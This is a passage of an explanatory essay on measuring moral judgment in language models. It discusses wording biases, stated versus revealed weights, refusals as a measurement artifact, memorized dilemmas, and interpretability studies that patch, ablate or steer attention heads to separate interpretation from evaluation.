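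Responsibility carried some weight in the models that answered without extended reasoning. They gave the kidney to Patient A in 37% of cases when Patient B had known the risks and in 13% when Patient B had no easy way to find out. People's ratings barely changed with what Patient B knew, so this knowledge influenced the models more than it influenced people. It isn't clear how much of that influence is due to weight, since the models' ratings of responsibility also changed.

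### Verdicts that follow the wording

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) distinguishes three things a model may be biased toward when it answers a yes-or-no moral question: a verdict, the word "yes" or "no", and the position of an option on the page. Some models answer "yes" both when asked if they approve of a course of action and when asked if they oppose it.

Suppose a model answers "yes" 60% of the time both to "Is this wrong?" and to "Is this acceptable?" Taken alone, the two results would suggest opposite conclusions about whether the model condemns the act. Counting a "no" to the second question as "wrong" gives 40%, and averaging that with the 60% from the first gives 50%. This removes a general bias towards "yes" if the bias is equally strong for both questions. Finding out whether the bias came from the word or from its position requires varying the two separately.

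The study did this in 1.35 million trials with ten models and found that the largest apparent biases came almost entirely from surface features. A researcher could easily mistake such a bias for a low or high threshold. Sauter and Schirmer reduced this risk by averaging over three forms of each question and two orders of the options. Construal questions need the same precaution, because "How much did the employee suffer?" and "How well did the employee cope?" might produce different interpretations of the same events.

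### Explanations are further answers

The weights a model reports may differ from the weights that affect its verdicts. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) prompts models for *stated* weights, by having them list up to five morally relevant features of a story and give them importance scores that add up to 100. A model might assign 60 points to intention and 20 to harm, even though changing the harm in the story moves its verdict three times as far as changing the intention. Comparing the stated weights with weights estimated from the model's verdicts on varied stories would show how far to trust the stated ones.

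Models and people explain their verdicts differently. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), models' ten most common values made up 82% of all the values they mentioned, while people's ten most common made up 35%. Autonomy accounted for 22% of models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. This could mean that models give autonomy more weight, or only that they use a narrower vocabulary to justify their verdicts.

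People can agree on a verdict for different reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) asked annotators and models to judge short cases and, for some of the cases, to select the principles behind their judgment, such as avoiding harm or keeping promises. Three leading models agreed with the majority of annotators in 88–89% of all cases. In everyday cases, the overlap between the principles a model and an annotator selected was 0.35, where 1 would mean identical selections. But the overlap between two annotators was only 0.42, so most of the mismatch isn't specific to models. Machidon and colleagues don't treat the principles selected by either models or annotators as evidence of what produced their verdicts.

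Word counts can also be skewed by the wording of the prompt. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* measures moral values by looking up the words of each explanation in a dictionary. It links answers about what is right with fairness, partly through the word "right", which also appears in the question "Is it right to report it in that situation?" Some of the apparent concern for fairness may therefore come from the model repeating the question's wording.

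Written extended reasoning raises the same doubts. In the kidney study, models that rated Patient B highly responsible and still chose at random usually acknowledged the responsibility in their reasoning, then set it aside in favor of fairness. This is consistent with giving responsibility little weight, but the change in ratings without a matching change in choices is better evidence. Tests that intervene on a model's internal components, as in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026), don't depend on the model's explanations.

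### Refusals that look like values

Developers train models to decline some requests and to answer others cautiously. In a moral experiment, this caution can look like a threshold or a weight, depending on how the researcher records it.

Suppose a model would rate a harmful act 6 out of 7 for wrongness and a harmless one 2, but gives a neutral 4 in half of its responses to each. The averages are then 5 and 3, a gap of 2 points rather than 4, so the model seems to give harm half its real weight. The neutral intention ratings that Fränken and colleagues received could have weakened the link between intention and permissibility in the same way. If the question is whether to act and the researcher counts every refusal as a decision to do nothing, the model will seem to have a high threshold for acting. Nie and colleagues noticed a similar pattern in the stories they examined, where GPT-4 and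 two other models tended to choose the same passive option whatever the circumstances.

Forcing a model to answer avoids missing data, but the forced answer may not match what the model would tell a user who simply asked for advice. For example, the prompts in *OMIT the Action* (2026), a study of the preference for inaction, instruct the model to answer "yes" or "no" without refusing or hedging. Reporting the refusal rate for each version of a story, along with the forced and unforced verdicts, would show how much the method matters.

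Hosseini and colleagues argue that training to avoid controversial answers can't fully explain the random choices about kidneys, because the models also rated the alternative as unfair. Those ratings rule out simple evasion, but the same training could have taught the models to give them. The origin of the preference matters little for separating construal from weight, because a trained rule that always favours a random choice still explains why the same construal leads to a different verdict. The origin does matter if the rule responds to particular words, such as "drugs", instead of to the features of the case.

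### Dilemmas the model has read before

Models have probably been trained on many published dilemmas and discussions of how people answer them. A model that gives the usual verdict on the trolley cases may be repeating its training data, so it could match people's average judgment without giving considerations anything like the weight people give them. If the memorized verdict is strong enough, giving the model a new interpretation of the case won't change its answer, and the researcher will wrongly attribute the remaining gap to values.

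Farid and colleagues traced more than 26,000 responses to their possible sources and found that only about 3% of the text matched the training data word for word, so direct copying is unlikely to explain their results. Recall could still explain them, because a model can learn that most people refuse to push the man off the bridge and say so in new words.

Newly written stories help because they can't have been in the model's training data. Fränken and colleagues used GPT-4 to write theirs, though their aim was to produce many carefully controlled dilemmas. GPT-4 also judged the stories, so they may match what it would predict unusually well. A researcher can also keep a famous case recognisable but change a fact that should reverse the verdict. In Cushman's welding story, Jenny's partner could be wearing gloves that no heat can penetrate, and Jenny could know this. If a model rates the harm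 as close to zero but condemns Jenny as severely as before, it may be recalling the original story. The researcher should then give the same facts to characters in a different setting, such as a cook passing a hot pan to a colleague who is wearing oven gloves, before concluding anything about how the model weighs those facts.

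## Do a language model's internal components separate interpretation from evaluation?

Researchers can also change the internal computations of an *open-weight* model, one whose developers have published its internal numbers, while it produces an answer. Suppose one part of the model represented how much a victim suffered and another part turned that into a verdict. A researcher could then change the first part and leave the second alone, which nobody can do with a person.

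### Copying, removing and adding activity

A language model splits a text into words and pieces of words and processes them in a series of layers. Each word has a *hidden state*, a long list of numbers that every layer updates. Some of the updates come from *attention heads*, components that bring in information from earlier words. The model uses the last word's hidden state to predict the next word. If the text is "Mocking a crying child at the playground is morally", the probabilities the model gives to words like "wrong" and "acceptable" serve as its moral judgment.

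In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Davide Liga, Liuwen Yu and Matteo Magnini intervene in this process in three ways:

- Copying: They run the model on the sentence about mocking, but replace one head's output with what it produced for a sentence about comforting the child. If the verdict becomes more favourable, the head passes on some difference between the sentences that matters to the verdict.
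- Removing: They replace a head's output with its average, so that it no longer depends on the sentence. If the model then distinguishes less between mocking and comforting, it needed that head.
- Adding: They take the average difference between the hidden states for acceptable and unacceptable acts and add it to the hidden state for another sentence. If the verdict improves, this difference is enough to change it.

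These interventions don't show whether a component belongs to interpretation or evaluation. Mocking a child is more wrong than comforting one, and it also makes the child feel worse. The verdict would change whether we copied a head that passes on "the child feels worse" or one that passes on "this is bad".

### Morals, manners and raffles

Liga and colleagues wanted to know whether the heads that change moral verdicts are specific to morality. Such a head might respond to moral content, to any judgment of someone's conduct, or just to the word "morally". To distinguish these possibilities, they wrote pairs of short phrases that differ by a word or so. Five annotators who didn't know each pair's category rated 242 pairs, and 227 met criteria set in advance.

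Of these pairs, 80 are moral and 107 involve prudence, etiquette, taste or evidence, such as a pair that contrasts greeting the host of a party with avoiding them. The other 40 describe better and worse things or situations rather than anyone's conduct. The annotators rated how far the difference within a pair was a moral one, on a scale from 0 to 3. The moral pairs averaged 2.8, and the 107 pairs about other norms averaged 0.2.

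The researchers tested 14 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. In each model, they had already used other sentences to find ten heads that seemed especially important for moral verdicts. They then copied every head, one at a time, and measured what share of the total effect came from these ten. They divided the share for moral pairs by the share for etiquette pairs, so shares of 12% and 10% would give a ratio of 1.2.

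Comparing the raw effects would have been misleading. In the smallest Llama model, nearly all heads had larger effects on moral sentences than on neutral ones, and the difference was reliable for 442 of 512 heads. The average effect on moral sentences was 2.25 times as large as on neutral sentences, but only 1.03 times as large as on sentences about other norms with the same wording.

| Ratio of the ten heads' shares | With "morally" | Without "morally" |
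|---|---|---|
| Moral pairs to pairs about other norms | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Moral pairs to pairs about things | 1.19 | 1.09 |
| Pairs about other norms to pairs about things | 1.19 | 1.21 |
| Pairs about other norms to pairs about a person's luck | 1.11 | 1.00 |

So the heads are about as involved in judging rudeness or carelessness as in judging cruelty. When the word "morally" is left out, they are slightly less involved in moral judgments.

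The last row is the most relevant to interpretation. It uses 58 more pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person and nobody's conduct is in question, such as winning or losing a raffle at a village fair. Three language models, rather than the annotators, checked these pairs. Without the word "morally", the heads are as involved here as when someone breaks a norm. They may therefore pass on how well or badly things go for a person, which in a moral case is part of the interpretation. Liga and colleagues call the heads a general evaluation circuit. That fits their results, but judging that it is bad for someone to lose a raffle is close to describing how that person fared.

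### What disappears with the heads

These heads also contribute to the models' judgments of sentences that the researchers didn't write. Liga and colleagues took 400 scenarios from the ETHICS benchmark, half labelled acceptable ("I trained my enormous dog to shake hands with people") and half unacceptable ("I smothered the crying baby in my arms"). Removing the ten heads reduced the difference between the models' average scores for the two groups by 37 to 39%, depending on the prompt. Removing ten random heads reduced it by 1 to 3%.

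After the removal, the models still scored a randomly chosen acceptable scenario higher than a randomly chosen unacceptable one 84 to 87% of the time, down from 89 to 93%. So the removal mainly made the verdicts less extreme.

The product problem also arises inside a model. Without the heads, the model may represent less harm in smothering a baby, or it may represent the same harm and give it less weight. A researcher could test this by removing the heads and asking the model how badly the baby was hurt. If that answer also changes, the heads affect more than evaluation.

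The heads' role also depends on how the model answers. When the models had to choose between the two versions of a moral pair, labelled A and B, only 6 of the 14 models were damaged more by removing the ten heads than by removing any of 20 random sets of heads. The evidence for a shared circuit is therefore stronger for verdicts in words like "good" and "wrong" than for choices between A and B.

In every model, verdicts on both versions of a pair became more favorable when the average difference in activity between acceptable and unacceptable acts was added in a late layer. This happened whether the pair was about morals, other norms or things, so it resembles a change in the threshold.

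### Recognising that a matter is moral

The models can identify which standard applies to a phrase. When the prompt ended in "is a matter of", they gave the highest probability to words for the annotators' standard in 81 to 92% of cases, compared with 20% expected from guessing among the five standards. The eight smaller models also represented the standard when they weren't prompted for it.

This information has only a small effect on the verdict. Liga and colleagues removed it from the hidden state or replaced it with information about another standard. In seven of the eight models, this weakened the preference for the better version of a moral pair by 2 to 11% and affected other pairs less or not at all.

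Interpretation may still matter to the models' verdicts. Recognising that something is a moral matter is "construal" only in Van Bavel and colleagues' sense of choosing a standard, and the researchers didn't remove what the models represent about how much the child in the playground suffers or whether anyone meant to cause the suffering.

### Your child's seatbelt and your own

Liga and colleagues came closer to varying only one part of the construal, using paired items they call twins. One twin contrasts driving off with and without fastening your child's seatbelt, and the other makes the same contrast for your own seatbelt. The action is the same, but someone else bears the risk in the first twin. The researchers wrote 35 pairs of twins and, using three language models, confirmed the intended labels for both twins in 23 pairs.

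The researchers tested each of the 14 models with and without the word "morally", which makes 28 comparisons. In 11 of these, the verdicts on the two versions were reliably further apart when the harm fell on someone else than when it fell on the person acting. No comparison showed the reverse. The researchers conclude that the models often weigh harm to others more than the same harm to oneself.

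But the models may interpret the two harms differently. An unbelted child may seem more likely to die in a crash than an unbelted adult, and a child can't consent to the risk. A model that gave all harm the same weight could still judge leaving the child unbelted more harshly. The researcher would need to ask how likely and severe the injury is in each case before attributing the difference to weight.

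None of the components Liga and colleagues identified explains much of this difference. In the eight smaller models, the ten heads had similar shares for both twins. They also removed a few hundred neurons per model, smaller units that had responded differently to moral pairs than to other pairs. In the smallest Llama model, removing them weakened the preference by 5.9% when the harm fell on others and by 5.4% when it fell on the person acting. So these neurons seem to respond mainly to the kind of situation, such as a dangerous drive, and hardly at all to who is in danger.

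### What labelled neurons can tell us

Another approach is to look at which neurons are active during a moral dilemma and what they usually respond to. Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, did this for one model and 54 moral prompts. They used Transluce, a platform on which an AI system describes what each neuron responds to. They counted a neuron as ethics-related if its description contained a word from a list including "moral", "harm" and "justice". They then ranked the active neurons by how strongly each responded compared with its usual range.

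About 5% of the neurons counted as ethics-related in each of the four groups of prompts, but their ranks differed. The highest-ranked ethics-related neuron typically came third in the two groups of trolley cases and ninth in the other two groups. It came only 78th when the model had to rank Haidt's moral foundations, although that prompt was full of moral vocabulary. It came 43rd for a question about healthcare and 42nd for one about tax policy. Dasdan and colleagues conjecture that a concrete choice about harming identifiable people, rather than moral vocabulary, makes ethics-related neurons prominent.

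They also point out exceptions. The highest-ranked ethics-related neuron came second for an abstract question about America's role in the world, but 37th for a story about implanting false memories in a dying child. The rankings are noisy too, since two nearly identical trolley prompts gave ranks of 4 and 2. The researchers had only one usable response per prompt. Their measurements also combine activity from reading the prompt and writing the answer, so an ethics-related neuron may rank high because the model's answer discusses ethics. To test the conjecture, they propose measuring activity before the model answers, while varying how concrete the harm is and keeping the moral vocabulary the same.

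Even a successful test wouldn't separate interpretation from evaluation, because a neuron that responds to descriptions of injuries and one that responds to accusations of injustice would both count as ethics-related. Dasdan and colleagues also didn't intervene on any neurons, so they don't claim that the active ones affected the verdicts.

Liga and colleagues searched the hidden states for patterns that distinguish moral from neutral sentences, but the patterns they found mostly respond to the word "morally", so labeling them "moral" could also mislead. The patterns were nearly as active for "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" as for sentences about moral matters.

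### Changing the construal from inside

A shared evaluation circuit is compatible with the construal thesis, but two models with the same circuit could still give harm different weights. The shares that Liga and colleagues compare can't show that difference, because dividing by the total discards the size of the effects. For example, training the smallest Llama model to follow instructions reduced the heads' total effect on moral sentences by 48% but barely changed how that effect was divided among them. A separate moral circuit would be just as compatible with the thesis if it used the same weights in every judge.

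Testing the thesis requires changing what a model represents about a case. Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025) come close to doing this in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*. They asked three models to rate how intentional a side effect was in 80 scenarios. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing it will kill babies and not caring. Like the people in Knobe's experiments, the models rated harmful side effects as more intentional than helpful ones. This pattern was much weaker before *finetuning*, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions.

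Raimondi and colleagues then copied the hidden state from the earlier version of a model into one layer of the finetuned version, which was enough to eliminate the effect. This changes how a model interprets a story without changing the text. But they asked the model only about intention, so we don't know whether it would also have judged Bill less harshly. The copied hidden state contains the results of all earlier layers, so copying it may have changed much more than how the model represents intention. A model that understood the question poorly would also rate harmful and helpful side effects alike.

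Like the study by Liga and colleagues, *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) adds directions to the hidden state. Its directions are for the moral foundations, and Dasdan and colleagues report that adding them changes the models' answers. But a direction for care could change an answer by increasing either the suffering the model represents or the weight it gives to the same suffering. The study adds the direction at the last word of the prompt, after the model has processed the whole story, so a researcher who wants to change the represented harm should probably intervene earlier, at the words that describe the victim.

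A better test would start with two models that disagree. Suppose model A rates the harm in a story at 6 and its wrongness at 5, while model B rates them at 4 and 3. The researcher finds a direction for harm using accidents that are nobody's fault, such as a falling branch that bruises or breaks a hiker's arm. Adding this direction to B's hidden state should raise its harm rating to 6 without changing its ratings of intention, cause or likelihood. The researcher doesn't modify the evaluating heads, so they can respond to the change.

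If B's wrongness rating rises to 5, the difference in perceived harm explains the disagreement. If it rises only to 3.8, the remaining 1.2 points must come from the weights, the threshold, or a part of the construal that the researcher didn't measure. The researcher could repeat the test while holding the evaluating heads' output at its original values, to see whether perceived harm affects the verdict through them. The researcher could do the same with intention, using harmless acts done on purpose or by accident.

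The added direction must also be small enough for the model to keep working normally. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) checks this by comparing the changed hidden state with the model's usual activity. At the paper's usual strength, 94.2% of the values in the hidden state stayed within three standard deviations of their usual average. Without any intervention, 99.7% would do so if the values followed a normal distribution, so the added direction produced noticeably more unusual values.

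The hardest part may be finding a direction for harm that doesn't also mean "bad". Breaking an arm is worse than bruising it, so the direction could closely resemble the general one that made every kind of sentence look better or worse. Adding it would then change B's verdict directly, and the researcher would wrongly credit the change to interpretation. A direction for harm alone should make the model expect the hiker's arm to take longer to heal without making a mural seem uglier.
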